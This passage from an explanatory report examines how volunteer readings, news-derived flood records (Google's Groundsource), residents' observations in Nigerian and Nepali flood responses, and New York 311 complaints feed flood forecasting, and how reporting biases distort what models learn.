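Volunteers were more useful where there was no sensor. When their readings had no long gaps, volunteers at three sites on separate tributaries generally gave better forecasts than the single official sensor, although in one of the three floods this held only for short lead times. Combining the sensor with volunteers elsewhere gave the best forecasts. Mazzoleni and colleagues therefore recommend using volunteers to supplement official sensors, and expect them to add little where the sensor network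 is already dense.

All these results are somewhat optimistic because the volunteer readings were synthetic. On the first three rivers, the readings came from the same gauge record that the researchers later used to score the forecasts, so the simulated volunteers had no systematic error. The models for these rivers also used measured rainfall instead of forecast rain. The Bacchiglione test did use forecast rain, which was too low, and its simulated readings came from the authority's own model run with the correct rain. That test shows the filter can correct the effects of a poor rain forecast. It doesn't show whether volunteers can also reveal faults in the river model itself, because the readings contained the same faults.

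### Where observers stand and whether they keep reporting

A later simulation by Mazzoleni, Cortes Arevalo and colleagues (2018), *Exploring the influence of citizen involvement on the assimilation of crowdsourced observations*, used the May 2013 flood on the Bacchiglione, which had disrupted traffic upstream of Vicenza. Besides official sensors and volunteers at staff gauges, it included people who estimate the water level with a phone anywhere along the river. The study assumed that these mobile observers had an error of 20% to 50% of the flow, because they have no marked board to read and the shape of the riverbed is often unknown.

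The best place for an observer depended on how far ahead the forecast was. For a forecast one hour ahead in Vicenza, readings from the last stretch of river before the city helped most. At four hours, readings from the upstream tributaries and the upper river were more valuable. Water takes around 22 hours to reach the forecast point from the outlet of one of the main tributaries, so forecasting hours ahead requires information about water that has not yet reached the city.

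The researchers defined involvement as the probability of receiving a reading in a given hour. At an involvement of 0.5, they would receive 24 readings from a site during the 48-hour flood. They had no data on how willing local people were to take part, because the WeSenseIt trial had attracted too few participants to judge. They therefore counted the residents within 500 m of the river, assumed that 41% of them had a suitable phone, and made involvement depend on three possible motives.

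Involvement rises with population and is highest in the city if people report mainly for their own purposes, but it is highest in small settlements if they report because they belong to a community of peers. A third version of the model added a few enthusiasts who report for the public good wherever they live. The version based on the community motive gave the best forecasts, largely because the small settlements lie upstream. When the researchers added observers in Vicenza by raising phone ownership there to 80%, the score improved by at most 0.04.

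Even when the maximum involvement was halved, the volunteers' readings still improved the forecast substantially. The score dropped steeply only when the maximum fell below about 0.2. Enthusiasts mattered most in that range, because they kept sending some readings after others had stopped.

This result depends on volunteers dropping out at random. In a real flood, people are likely to stop when the riverbank becomes dangerous or night falls, and the simulation did not distinguish day from night. Involvement could then average 0.5 even with no readings around the peak. Such a gap would resemble the hours without readings that worsened the results most in the 2017 simulations.

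Two more assumptions favoured the volunteers. Their level of involvement affected how many readings came in but not how accurate the readings were. When several readings arrived at once, the software kept the one with the smallest error, which was possible because the researchers had assigned each reading's error. A water authority that receives two readings from strangers would not know their errors.

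The researchers tested systematic errors by making the mobile observers consistently read up to 30% too low or too high. Low readings made the forecast worse, but high readings improved it, because the model was already underestimating the flood and the two errors partly cancelled out. The same overestimate could make the forecast worse in another flood. These errors had very little effect when the simulation also included the official sensors and staff gauges.

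The authority on the Bacchiglione avoids some of these problems by asking civil protection volunteers for water levels. It chooses where and when they measure, which it can't do with reports that people send on their own initiative, and uses their readings to check the model's results almost as soon as they appear.

### What real readings look like

CrowdWater, a citizen science project at the University of Zurich, collects real water levels through a phone app. The app adds a picture of a staff gauge to a photograph of the stream. Later observers compare the water with this virtual gauge and report a class, such as one step higher than before. Nobody has to install anything in the stream, but a class has no fixed height in metres. To use the classes in a Kalman filter, a modeller must first calibrate them at each site, much as the seismologists calibrated their questionnaire.

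In *Quality and timing of crowd-based water level class observations*, Etter, Strobl and colleagues (2020) compared volunteers' water level reports with measured levels. Volunteers used an app at nine sites. At twelve others, a signpost asked passers-by to fill in a paper form and leave it in a letterbox. The app data were of higher quality, possibly because one person had sent most of the reports at each app site, while almost every paper form came from a different person.

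That explanation would support the simulations' emphasis on accuracy, and it suggests giving each regular observer a separate value of R. It also raises the problem of consistent bias, which the simulations left out. If one person consistently places the water a class too high, their errors are not independent, and the filter will increasingly underestimate its uncertainty as their readings accumulate. A regular observer's errors are at least easier to correct, since a few comparisons with a measured level would reveal the bias.

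Real volunteers sent more reports from May to September than in other months. This timing suits rivers that flood after summer storms better than rivers that flood in winter. The reports covered a range of flows, and the app produced a larger share of observations at high water than the forms did. This is encouraging because correcting a flood model matters most at high water.

Etter and colleagues tested the readings, not a forecast that used them. Mazzoleni and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Starkey and others, which is the closest evidence they give on modelling with real observations. Starkey and others found that adding a local network of community observations to the official one significantly improved the description of how a catchment responds to rain. This supports combining the two sources, though describing a catchment's response is easier than forecasting its next flood.

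### From news articles to training data

Volunteers with a staff gauge can't help much with flash floods, which typically start within six hours of heavy rain and can fill streets far from any river. Developers also lack the data to train a model on these floods, because no network of instruments has recorded where and when they happened. Satellites often miss them because they are so short. The Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), run by the United Nations and the European Commission, lists about 10,000 events, mainly those with a high impact.

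In March 2026 Google released Groundsource, a much larger record taken from news reports. It contains 2.6 million flood events from more than 150 countries since 2000 (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026, *Introducing Groundsource*). Its human sources are the residents and officials who told reporters about floods and the reporters who decided to write about them, none of whom intended to supply data for a forecasting model.

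The process starts with about 5 million news articles that have flooding as a main subject. Software extracts the text, which may be in any of 80 languages, and translates it into English. Google's language model Gemini then separates reports of actual floods from warnings, policy meetings and general discussions of risk. It uses the article's publication date to convert expressions such as "last Tuesday" into a date. It also identifies the places that flooded, down to neighbourhoods and streets, and mapping software turns these into areas on a map.

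A final step groups reports into events by place and date, so a story that many newspapers copy should count only once. According to a summary of Google's preprint on the website *google groundsource explorer*, this step also discards any event larger than 5,000 square kilometres, more than 500 km across or longer than seven days. One large flood can still appear as several records if articles name several towns, so the 2.6 million records are not all separate floods.

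Google's staff checked 400 randomly chosen records by hand. They found 60% accurate in both place and time, and 82% accurate enough to be useful, for example because the record gave the right administrative district or was within a day of the flood's reported peak. The margin of error on the 82% figure is about four percentage points either way. If that figure holds for the whole dataset, nearly half a million records are not accurate enough to be useful.

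The stricter figure may be more relevant for training a flash-flood model. A model that predicts floods for the next 24 hours learns from weather data paired with whether a flood followed. If a flood is recorded one day late, it is paired with the next day's weather, which may have been dry, and the day of the storm is recorded as having no flood. A model can still learn the general pattern from enough correct records, but these errors make it harder to learn.

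Groundsource also contains 85% to 100% of the severe floods that GDACS listed between 2020 and 2026. This is good evidence that the pipeline finds major disasters, but little indication of how many small floods it misses, because the disasters in GDACS are the most likely to make the news.

### The flash-flood model

Google used these events to train the model behind its urban flash-flood forecasts, which it launched on the same day. The model estimates the probability of a flash flood in the next 24 hours for each 20 by 20 km square. Its main component is a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network designed for sequences. According to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*, the inputs are the past seven days of weather, a forecast for the next 24 hours, and fixed facts about the area such as climate, soil, land use and human impacts. *DL for Flood Forecasting*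 (2026), a set of slides from a developers' conference of CIROH, an American hydrology institute, shows the model alongside Google's separate system for river floods.

A square of this size covers 400 square kilometres, enough to contain a whole city. The forecast can therefore put a city on alert, but it can't identify which underpass will flood. Google attributes the coarse resolution mainly to the global weather data. The advantage of using only such data is that the model doesn't need the local radar and detailed hydrological maps that many poorer countries lack.

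The flash flood forecasts cover only squares with more than about 100 people per square kilometre, or roughly 40,000 people in each square. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) explain in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* that they started with cities because news reports are denser there. The distribution of news reports therefore determined where the service is available.

### How uneven coverage affects what the model learns

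Within the cities it covers, the model still learns from recorded floods, which are only some of the floods that occurred. If training treats a day without a record as a day without a flood, then what the model learns is

probability of a recorded flood = probability of a flood × share of floods that reach the dataset

The second factor is the reporting rate, here for a whole chain of people and software. The invented figures below compare two towns with the same weather and the same true risk:

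| | Well-covered town | Poorly covered town |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a flood in this weather | 20% | 20% |
| Share of floods that reach the dataset | 80% | 20% |
| Probability the model learns | 16% | 4% |
| Real floods among 100 alerts | 60 | 60 |
| Alerts that the dataset confirms | 48 | 12 |

If Google sent an alert whenever the probability exceeded 10%, only the first town would get a warning. The model can make this mistake without any data on newspapers. It receives data on population and land use, so if densely built areas have more reporters, it can learn a higher risk for those areas partly because their floods are reported more often. If its inputs don't distinguish the two towns, it will learn a probability near the average, 10%, which is too low for both.

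Testing the model on more of the same news won't reveal the error. In the poorly covered town, the model predicts a flood 4% of the time and the dataset records one 4% of the time, so the forecast looks well calibrated. Google tests the model on periods and places held back from training, which is a sound way to check whether it has merely memorised its examples, but the news from the test places has the same kind of gaps.

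Editors are probably also more likely to cover a flood that kills people than one that ruins a few cellars, so the model's data include a larger share of serious floods than of minor ones. This bias is fairly tolerable for a warning service, but it means that a low forecast probability is weak evidence against a minor flood.

Coverage also changes over time. Google's chart shows recorded floods rising along with the amount of digitised news, and most of the data comes from 2020 to 2025. In their conference abstract *Groundsource*, Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge biases towards recent events, populated areas and places with good coverage, but still suggest using the dataset to study trends in flooding. That would require separating the growth in floods from the growth in news, which isn't possible from the counts alone.

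A smaller dataset has the same problem. In *Creating a national urban flood dataset for China from news texts*, Fu, Schultz and colleagues (2025) identified 7,595 urban floods in 2,051 Chinese counties from 2000 to 2022. The number of recorded floods rises over the period, and the researchers say the data reflect both natural and societal influences.

Africa is a particular concern, and *Dissecting Groundsource*, an analysis of the open data, discusses ways to fix what it calls the "Africa gap". A low event count alone can't show how large such a gap is, since a region may have had few floods or its floods may not have been reported in any digitised newspaper. Statisticians can sometimes estimate missing reports if they have other evidence of where floods occurred.

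### How good the forecasts are

Zlydenko and Cohen use Groundsource to calculate precision, the share of alerts that a recorded flood followed. They use the floods in GDACS to calculate recall, the share of floods that the model predicted. GDACS provides a partly independent check because it doesn't depend on Google's news pipeline, although it covers mainly high-impact events.

The measured precision understates the true precision because an alert counts as a false alarm if no newspaper reported the flood that followed (see the table's last row). When Google's staff examined 100 alerts from each continent, they found that many of the apparent false alarms had been real floods. Differences in precision between countries are hard to interpret because they depend on the press as well as the model. Google finds that precision and recall in much of South America and South-East Asia equal those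 in the richest countries. If newspapers in those regions miss more floods, the true precision may be higher than in rich countries.

Performance is modest by any of these measures. Google's researchers estimated that the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings, scored on the same grid and time window, would catch 22% of the floods, and that a recorded flood would follow 44% of the warnings. Google's model achieves similar results in many of the countries that flood most often. The comparison is rough because the service didn't design its warnings for the squares and 24-hour periods to which the researchers converted them. It does show that a model can match an established national service and still miss most of the floods on the list.

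Google left countries with fewer than ten recorded floods out of its comparison because their scores would be unreliable. Many African countries have little ground truth apart from Groundsource, so nobody can yet say how accurate the forecasts are there. Aid organisations have already begun to use Google's flood forecasts to trigger payments in Africa, which makes independent observations on the ground more valuable.

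## Village observers and AI flood forecasts in Nigerian cash aid

One of these organisations is GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor people's mobile phones. In 2024 it ran a programme in Kogi State, Nigeria, where the Niger and Benue rivers meet, to pay people before a flood rather than after it. A warning alone is often not enough there. *From early warnings to anticipatory action* (Pelumi and Ogunwumi, 2026) describes households that take the warning seriously but can't afford to act on it.

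GiveDirectly relied on residents' observations of the river to help decide when to send payments, and on their statements about where they lived to help decide who should receive them.

### The earlier pilots

In GiveDirectly's first attempt in Kogi, in 2022, the money arrived weeks after the flooding. Staff had planned to pay about 6,000 families once a major flood began, but they didn't start enrolling people until mid-September, just before the peak of the flood season.

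As Cyclone Freddy approached Mozambique in March 2023, GiveDirectly ran a pilot that sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages where a model predicted dangerous river levels. The payments went out in time, but severe floods hit some neighbouring villages instead. Staff could see that the storm would probably hit hardest far to the north, but they had enrolled nobody there. In its account of the two pilots, GiveDirectly said it would cover larger areas, use more than one trigger and learn more from communities' experience of past floods.

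### From a river forecast to a payment

In May 2024 GiveDirectly chose six of 41 wards in and around Ibaji, a flood-prone part of Kogi. It used Google's record of past floods, wealth data and advice from Nigeria's hydrological agency. Floods had affected more than 1% of the population of each chosen ward in the previous five years. The six wards contain 53 communities, and each is cut off when the roads flood.

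The timing of payments depended on Flood Hub, Google's system for forecasting river floods up to seven days ahead. Because a forecast of the river's height doesn't by itself show which land will flood, hydrologists at a partner organisation, JBA Global Resilience, turned the forecasts into maps of the area that the water would cover. A community met the trigger for payment when the map showed at least 20% of its area under water. According to GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025), most programmes of this kind set one trigger for a whole local government area, while this one could target areas up to ten times smaller.

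Lowering the threshold means paying more people who turn out not to need the money, but missing fewer floods. For a later programme in Bangladesh, GiveDirectly set a much higher threshold, requiring a forecast that more than half of a village would flood, according to the news site The Xylom.

All 53 communities flooded in October 2024. This supports the choice of wards, but it is little evidence that the trigger works, because there was no dry community to test whether it would withhold money.

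### What residents' observations contributed

Every day, GiveDirectly compared the AI forecast with residents' observations of the water level and their knowledge of past floods. It believes this caught some early floods that the forecast might have missed. That is plausible, since small differences in terrain can make one village flood before its neighbour, and residents know these differences from experience.

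However, GiveDirectly doesn't report how much weight the observations had, or what staff did when residents and the forecast disagreed. The rule for disagreements determines which mistakes a programme makes. Suppose that the forecast meets the trigger in 70% of weeks with a flood and 20% of weeks without one. Residents report dangerous water in 80% of weeks with a flood and 10% of weeks without one. If their errors are independent, the possible rules give these results:

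| Rule for paying | Flood weeks with a payment | Dry weeks with a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 70% | 20% |
| Residents alone | 80% | 10% |
| Either is enough | 94% | 28% |
| Both must agree | 56% | 2% |

Village observers caught floods that the forecast missed, which suggests that either source was enough to act on. But GiveDirectly calls the daily comparison "cross-checking", which suggests that staff wanted both to agree. Staff may instead have judged each case separately, which would make the method hard to repeat elsewhere.

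Waiting for residents to confirm a forecast also takes time. The forecast can give several days' notice, but nobody can see the river rising until it has begun to rise. Using residents' knowledge of past floods doesn't cause this delay, because staff can adjust each community's trigger before the season.

The observers also had a financial interest in reporting high water, since it brought money to their community. GiveDirectly mentions no exaggerated reports. If observers did exaggerate, averaging their reports would not have removed the bias, because they all had the same incentive.

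*Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (Mandefro, 2026), a review of humanitarian projects, reports an accuracy of 83% for the flood predictions. The review relies on what organisations reported about themselves. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate missed floods from false alarms, or show how much the residents added to the forecast.

### How a payment affects self-reports

People who describe an earthquake to the USGS are not paid, but in Kogi, a person whom GiveDirectly accepted as a resident of an eligible ward received $105 before or during the flood and another $210 later. The median recipient's income was about $3 a week, so the first payment alone equaled about 35 weeks' income.

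Staff held meetings in every ward to explain who was eligible, and made clear that enrolling didn't guarantee a payment. People then dialled a short code and entered their age, location, identity and bank details. The number of people fell steeply as GiveDirectly checked their answers:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Enrolled by phone within two weeks | 38,000 |
| Said they lived in one of the six wards | 18,000 |
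| Spoke to the call centre | 15,000 |
| Passed the check by phone | about 5,000 |
| Went on to a check in person | about 8,000 |
| Confirmed as eligible | about 4,600 |

The callers asked questions that a resident should be able to answer, such as the name of a local clan leader or the nearest hospital. Field staff then checked the 5,000 people who had passed and another 3,000 whom the callers could not reach. Community leaders helped establish who lived there, using their local expertise to check other people's reports rather than to watch the river.

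Only about a quarter of those who claimed to live in an eligible ward passed every check, though the rest were not necessarily lying. Some told the callers that they lived elsewhere, and staff never found others despite five calls and two visits. People with a farm or relatives in a ward may have thought they were entitled to apply. But two thirds of the people who spoke to the call centre did not pass, and few adults are mistaken about where they live, so the money probably attracted many false claims. Yet 20,000 people disqualified themselves by giving an address outside the eligible wards. They either answered honestly despite the incentive or didn't know which wards qualified.

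The phone check was not enough by itself. About 400 people who passed it must have failed the in-person check, or more if any of the 3,000 unreachable people turned out to be eligible. Quiz questions can also become less useful as applicants tell each other the answers.

Community leaders can also make mistakes or favour people they know. A common reason for rejection was that the leaders didn't recognise the applicant as a resident, which could exclude someone who had recently moved there. The leaders checked residence, not need, so some better-off people received money. GiveDirectly did not try to identify the poorest households within a ward, as some programmes do with algorithms.

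Enrolling by phone saved at least $80,000 in staff costs, but people without a phone could not enrol, and later visits covered only people who had enrolled. In a 2016 survey, about 85% of rural people in Kogi owned or had access to a mobile phone. Those without one probably include the poorest and the oldest. Some people with phones also had trouble enrolling, because they had left their phones elsewhere to charge or had to climb a tree or a roof to get a signal. Scammers posing as GiveDirectly staff also charged honest applicants fake registration fees.

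### Who received the money before the peak

GiveDirectly paid 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October 2024, before the flood peaked on 21 October. It paid another 1,400 people on 24 October, three days after the peak, because staff had paused payments in two wards to resolve doubts about people's identities. GiveDirectly says at the top of its account that all of the more than 4,600 recipients were paid before the peak, but the dates further down show that about 30% were not. The checks that false claims require can therefore also delay money for genuine residents.

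A seven-day forecast issued on 29 August could not have predicted a peak in late October, so the trigger must have responded to the river's rise earlier in the season. Even the early payments, made before the peak, may therefore have come after the water had reached some villages. Recipients did describe using the money to build bamboo rafts, store food and move children to higher ground.

GiveDirectly also reports that median weekly income rose from 4,500 to 10,000 naira, and that the share of recipients facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%. These figures compare the programme's recipients before and after, with no control group, so they can't isolate the effect of paying early. Part of the change could come from the season, other aid or the later and larger payment.

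### A randomised trial in Adamawa

A trial in Adamawa State, north-east Nigeria, gives better evidence on timing. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, ran it in 2022 with the International Food Policy Research Institute. Google's charitable arm has funded the programmes of both the IRC and GiveDirectly, according to Context, a news service of the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

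The IRC registered 2,095 households in six flood-prone communities and selected 1,450 at random. It randomly assigned half of these to receive 195,000 naira (about $400) before the flood and the other half to receive it afterwards. Every household received early warnings from trained local volunteers.

According to the IRC's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes*, the platform that triggered the early payment combined indigenous knowledge with river, weather and satellite data. *Anticipatory cash transfer for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) describes the trigger in detail but lists thresholds only for water level, river flow and rainfall. At one gauge, the river had reached 6.33 m on 17 July, below the flood threshold of 6.5 m. Five days later, the meteorological agency forecast an 80% chance of above-normal rain in early August, and the IRC went ahead with the payment.

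Local knowledge had a clearer role in other parts of the programme. Focus groups and interviews helped the IRC identify the communities most at risk. The warnings also told residents to watch the Benue for changes in colour and for floating leaves. Residents used these observations to protect themselves, and no payment depended on them.

The IRC made the early payment on 27 July, when flash floods had already cut three of the six communities off from the main road. A dry spell followed that lasted 18 days instead of the forecast eight, and the main flooding came later. The second group was due to receive its cash soon after the flood but had to wait until 7 November, about two months later than planned, because the flooding lasted so long and access was difficult.

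The researchers surveyed both groups in December. Early cash led to more investment, with 57% of the early group buying productive assets such as farm equipment, compared with 44% of the later group. Early recipients also took more precautions, such as harvesting early or moving the household. Households took about two precautions on average, and early recipients took about 0.17 more, a difference that was statistically weak in one of the two analyses.

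Diet and life satisfaction did not differ clearly between the groups. The share of households with an acceptable diet rose from just over a third to 94% in both. GiveDirectly's before-and-after figures can therefore mislead, because comparing the early group only with its own past would have made the whole improvement look like an effect of early payment. The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the cash, since every household received some.

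The IRC's brief also reports that early cash reduced harmful ways of coping, such as skipping meals or selling assets, but Balana and colleagues do not list this among their main findings. On one index of such behaviour, 59% of the early group and 64% of the later group counted as food secure in the December survey. The later group had received its cash only about five weeks before the survey and the early group more than four months before, so any advantage during the flood could have disappeared by then. Pople and Coll-Black (2024), in *Adaptive Social Protection to Support Poor and Vulnerable People*, compare this trial with one in Nepal and find that the benefits of early cash appear soon after payment and that the two groups become more alike over time.

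The trial therefore tested when to pay, not the value of local knowledge. Both groups lived in the same communities, received the same warnings and depended on the same platform. To test local knowledge, an organisation could randomly choose some communities where residents' observations count towards the trigger and use the forecast alone in the others. It could more cheaply record each day whether the forecast alone would have triggered payment and what staff decided after hearing from residents, then compare both with satellite images of the flood.

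Larger programmes have gone ahead without such a test. In September 2025, forecasts from Flood Hub and a European system activated a joint plan by aid agencies and the government in Adamawa. The World Food Programme sent cash to more than 83,500 people within 72 hours. Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025) describes a trigger consisting of forecast thresholds and recommends setting up a central channel for community feedback.

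### Phone calls and text alerts in Nepal

Neither Nigerian programme has documented a case in which instruments failed and residents had to raise the alarm, but this happened in Nepal on 26 August 2026. At 08:37 a mass of rock and ice broke off a mountain and turned into a debris flow, which reached a border crossing 20 km downstream in about seven minutes. The gauge there reported every ten minutes. It sent a normal reading at 08:40, and the flow destroyed it before it could send another. Nepal's warning thresholds were meant for monsoon floods, which rise over hours.

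The national forecasters learned of the flood at about nine o'clock, when a district office called them. Waidyanatha (2026), in *Nepal's Bhotekoshi Disaster*, calculates that 38 minutes passed between the collapse and the first official text message, and that 23 of them were spent waiting for this call. The text told people along the river to stay somewhere safe and be on high alert. It didn't say how large the flood was, when it would arrive or where to go, and it was only in Nepali. Sending it to all 679,295 recipients, at about 200 messages a second, may have taken an hour.

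Private calls reached some people before the official text did. A head teacher received several at 09:10, five minutes before the earliest time given for the text, and sent about 900 pupils to higher ground. The flood buried the school ten minutes later, according to PreventionWeb's *During Nepal floods, decentralized, community-based warning saved lives* (2026). Callers could also repeat a warning if people didn't leave. After a friend's first call, the head of a veterinary hospital went up to the roof to watch the river. The friend rang again five minutes later, scolded him and got all 13 staff to leave (Raj, 2026, *A Friend's Call And An 'Earful' Saved Entire Team Of Veterinary Hospital*).

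The official warnings also seem to have helped, though not everywhere. Nepali Times' *Nepal disaster was a warning to fix its early-warning system* argues that the mass text saved many lives. A senior government hydrologist quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Nepal Floods* (2026) accepts that the alerts failed in Rasuwa, the district nearest the border, but thinks they may have saved hundreds of people further downstream. A human report prompted the official alert, which would have gone out sooner if the report had reached the forecasters directly.

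The evidence for the private calls also comes from survivors. By 10 October the police had counted 1,457 dead and 4,720 missing, and there is no record of how many of those people received a call or text in time to act on it.

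## Unreported floods in New York City's 311 data

New York City residents can phone, write or use an app to tell the city's 311 service about problems that aren't emergencies, such as potholes, rats and flooded streets. They made over 3 million requests in 2021. A neighbourhood without flood complaints may have stayed dry, or it may have flooded without anyone reporting it, and the complaint record looks the same in both cases. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) try to tell the two apart in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*.

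A model trained on flood complaints learns to predict where people will complain. If the city sends its crews to those places, people who were flooded but didn't report it wait longer for help.

### How complaints decide where officials look

New York has about 150,000 catch basins, the kerbside drains that carry rain off the streets. When leaves and rubbish block them, the street floods. The city's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) uses its cleaning history and 311 complaints to choose which basins to inspect, and visits each one at least every three years, according to its *DEP Flooding 101 Presentation*.

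Suppose two districts each have 50 blocked basins, and residents report 40 in the first and 10 in the second. Crews visit the reported basins and find them all blocked. The cleaning history now contains four times as many blockages in the first district, so a schedule based on it will send crews there more often, even if both districts complain equally the following year. The recorded entries are all correct, but the history omits the blocked basins that nobody visited, and only the three-yearly minimum limits the resulting error.

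DEP has begun to combine 311 complaints with evidence from flood sensors, live traffic cameras, social media posts and other agencies' field reports, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Is New York City Ready for Rain?*

Measuring fairness per complaint doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) proposes AI software that would classify New York's complaints and escalate some of them. Its fairness term divides escalations by complaints received. The paper acknowledges that this term inherits any difference in reporting rates unless somebody corrects the complaints first. In the example above, the city could escalate all 10 complaints from the second district and get a perfect score while 40 basins remained blocked.

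### A hidden flood state for each tract

Agostini and colleagues divide the city into census tracts, areas with about 4,000 residents on average. Each tract has a hidden state, flooded or dry, and a visible one, whether anyone there reported a flood. The visible states alone aren't enough to infer the hidden ones. If 8% of tracts have a report, perhaps 16% flooded and half of those had a report, or perhaps 80% flooded and a tenth of those did.

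The way out is that floods cluster. If a silent tract's neighbours all report flooding, it probably flooded too. The researchers describe this with the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and ecologists have used to map animals that observers often miss:

P(tract floods, given its neighbours) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (θ₀ + θ₁ × S)))

S is the number of flooded neighbours minus the number of dry ones. The parameter θ₀ sets how common floods are overall, and θ₁ sets how closely neighbours resemble each other. For Hurricane Ida, which hit the city in September 2021, the researchers estimated θ₁ at 0.15. At that value, changing one neighbour from dry to flooded multiplies the tract's odds of flooding by exp(4 × 0.15), or about 1.8.

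The second part of the model covers reporting:

P(report, if the tract flooded) = ψ

P(report, if the tract stayed dry) = 0

The reporting rate ψ differs between tracts. A logistic function, which keeps the rate between 0 and 1, calculates it from six facts about the residents: population, median age, median income, and the shares who have a bachelor's degree, who are white, and who live in owner-occupied homes.

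ψ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₀ + α₁X₁ + … + α₆X₆)))

Software estimates which tracts flooded and how often each kind of tract reports a flood together, by repeated sampling. It starts from a random guess about which tracts flooded, then redraws each tract's state based on its neighbours and on whether anyone there reported a flood. It then re-estimates the reporting rates from the tracts that currently count as flooded, and repeats the cycle tens of thousands of times. In effect, it finds which kinds of neighbourhood tend not to report when surrounding reports suggest a flood.

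Once the reporting rate is known, Bayes' rule gives the value of silence. If the neighbours suggest a probability p,

P(flood, given silence) = p × (1 − ψ) / (1 − p × ψ)

Take a tract where the neighbours suggest a 60% chance:

| Reporting rate | Chance of a flood after silence | Chance of a flood after a report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 100% |
| 50% | 43% | 100% |
| 90% | 13% | 100% |

In the first row, a lack of reports is almost no evidence that a tract didn't flood. The researchers estimated reporting rates for New York across this whole range, from about 10% to 90%. An inspector choosing between tracts without reports that have the same neighbours would therefore go to the one with the lowest reporting rate.

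The model can separate rare floods from rare reports only if floods cluster rather than strike tracts independently, so the researchers chose a starting assumption for θ₁ that rules out negative values and makes values near zero unlikely.

### The Hurricane Ida test

Ida brought the heaviest hour of rain in the city's history and killed at least 13 people there. Agostini and colleagues fitted their model to the first reports, up to the point when 8% of tracts had at least one, which took about four hours. Of the 2,221 tracts, 177 had a report in this training period and 346 had one in the test period, which ran to 8 September.

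The researchers scored each method's predictions of the later reports by the AUC, the area under a standard accuracy curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen tract that later reported ranks above one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing. They compared two versions of their model with two simpler methods that ignore under-reporting:

| Method | AUC | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate depends on demographics | 0.680 | 0.355 |
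| Same reporting rate everywhere | 0.682 | 0.360 |
| Share of neighbours that reported | 0.647 | 0.395 |
| Gaussian process (smooths reports over the map) | 0.629 | 0.417 |

Separating floods from reports improved the predictions by a modest but statistically clear amount. Letting the reporting rate depend on demographics did not improve the ranking and reduced the error only slightly.

The test also measures how well the model predicts reports, which is the wrong thing for judging the correction. The researchers recognise this, but they had no record of the floods themselves. The probability of a report is the probability of a flood multiplied by the reporting rate, so two models can agree on the probability of a report and disagree completely about both factors. An agency that wants to find unreported floods needs the probability of a flood.

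The researchers checked the hidden states in simulations, where they knew which tracts had flooded. The demographic version had an AUC of 0.642 for unreported floods, compared with 0.520 for the version with one reporting rate. But they had generated the simulated floods and reports from the demographic version, so the results show that the method can recover the truth, though far from perfectly, if its assumptions hold.

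### Who would get an inspection

The two versions predicted reports equally well, but inspectors relying on them would reach different people. The researchers imagined an agency that inspects the 100 silent tracts with the highest estimated chance of flooding. With one reporting rate for the whole city, non-white residents and people without a high school degree were underrepresented in these tracts relative to all silent tracts. The demographic version brought both groups' shares closer to their shares across all silent tracts. Results were similar for other numbers of inspections, and for poor residents and renters.

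Whether this is an improvement depends on where the flooding was. Matching the population would be the right result if floods hit every group equally, but they may not have. An allocation can also look fair because it contains little information. The Gaussian process matched the population fairly well too, which the researchers attribute to its choosing tracts almost at random.

The researchers pooled data from Ida and two other storms, Henri in 2021 and Ophelia in 2023, and found higher reporting rates in tracts with more people, more white residents and more owner-occupied homes. Averaged over the city, the estimated rate for white residents was 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. These are rates for the tracts where people live, because the data don't include who made the call.

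In the model's estimates, tracts with a higher population density seemed to report less, although more people on a street should mean more potential callers. Agostini and colleagues trace this to the model's assumption that, before any reports arrive, every tract has the same chance of flooding, whatever its size or elevation. A large tract has more land that can flood and so produces more reports. Because the model can't explain these by a higher flood risk, it estimates a higher reporting rate instead.

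This can reverse the ranking of silent tracts. In the invented example below, residents of both tracts report 40% of floods, but the first tract lies lower. The model wrongly gives both the average flood risk of 45%:

| | Low-lying tract | Higher tract |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of flooding | 60% | 30% |
| Storms with a report | 24% | 12% |
| Reporting rate the model infers | 53% | 27% |
| True chance of a flood after silence | 47% | 20% |
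| Model's chance of a flood after silence | 28% | 38% |

An agency using these estimates would inspect the higher tract first, even though the low-lying one is more than twice as likely to have flooded. If one group of residents lives mostly on low ground, its members would seem to report floods diligently and would lose inspections they needed.

When the researchers replaced the tracts with map rectangles of nearly equal area, the odd result for density disappeared. Most of the other demographic links, estimated one at a time, also lost statistical significance, possibly because there were fewer rectangles than tracts and they matched neighbourhood boundaries less well.

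### Reporting rates from duplicate reports

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, measure reporting without relying on data from neighbouring areas. They use repeat reports, since several people often report the same fallen tree. The first report shows that the problem exists, and the speed of later reports indicates how quickly people in that neighbourhood report such problems. From this they can estimate how long the problem probably existed before anyone reported it.

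The method assumes that reports of an existing problem arrive independently and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The best estimate of the rate is then

reporting rate = further reports / days observed after the first report

The count of further reports starts just after the first report, because nobody knows when the tree fell. It ends when the city inspects the problem or works on it, or after a fixed period such as 100 days. It can't end just before the second report, because the count would then always be zero.

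Suppose one neighbourhood's records cover 20 days of observation, spread over several fallen branches, and contain four further reports. The reporting rate is 4/20, or 0.2 a day, so the average wait for a first report is 1/0.2, or 5 days. Another neighbourhood has one further report in 20 days, so its rate is 0.05 a day and its average wait is 20 days. If a branch lies in the street for 10 days before somebody clears it, the chance that nobody reports it is exp(−0.2 × 10), or 14%, in the first neighbourhood and exp(−0.05 × 10), or 61%, in the second.

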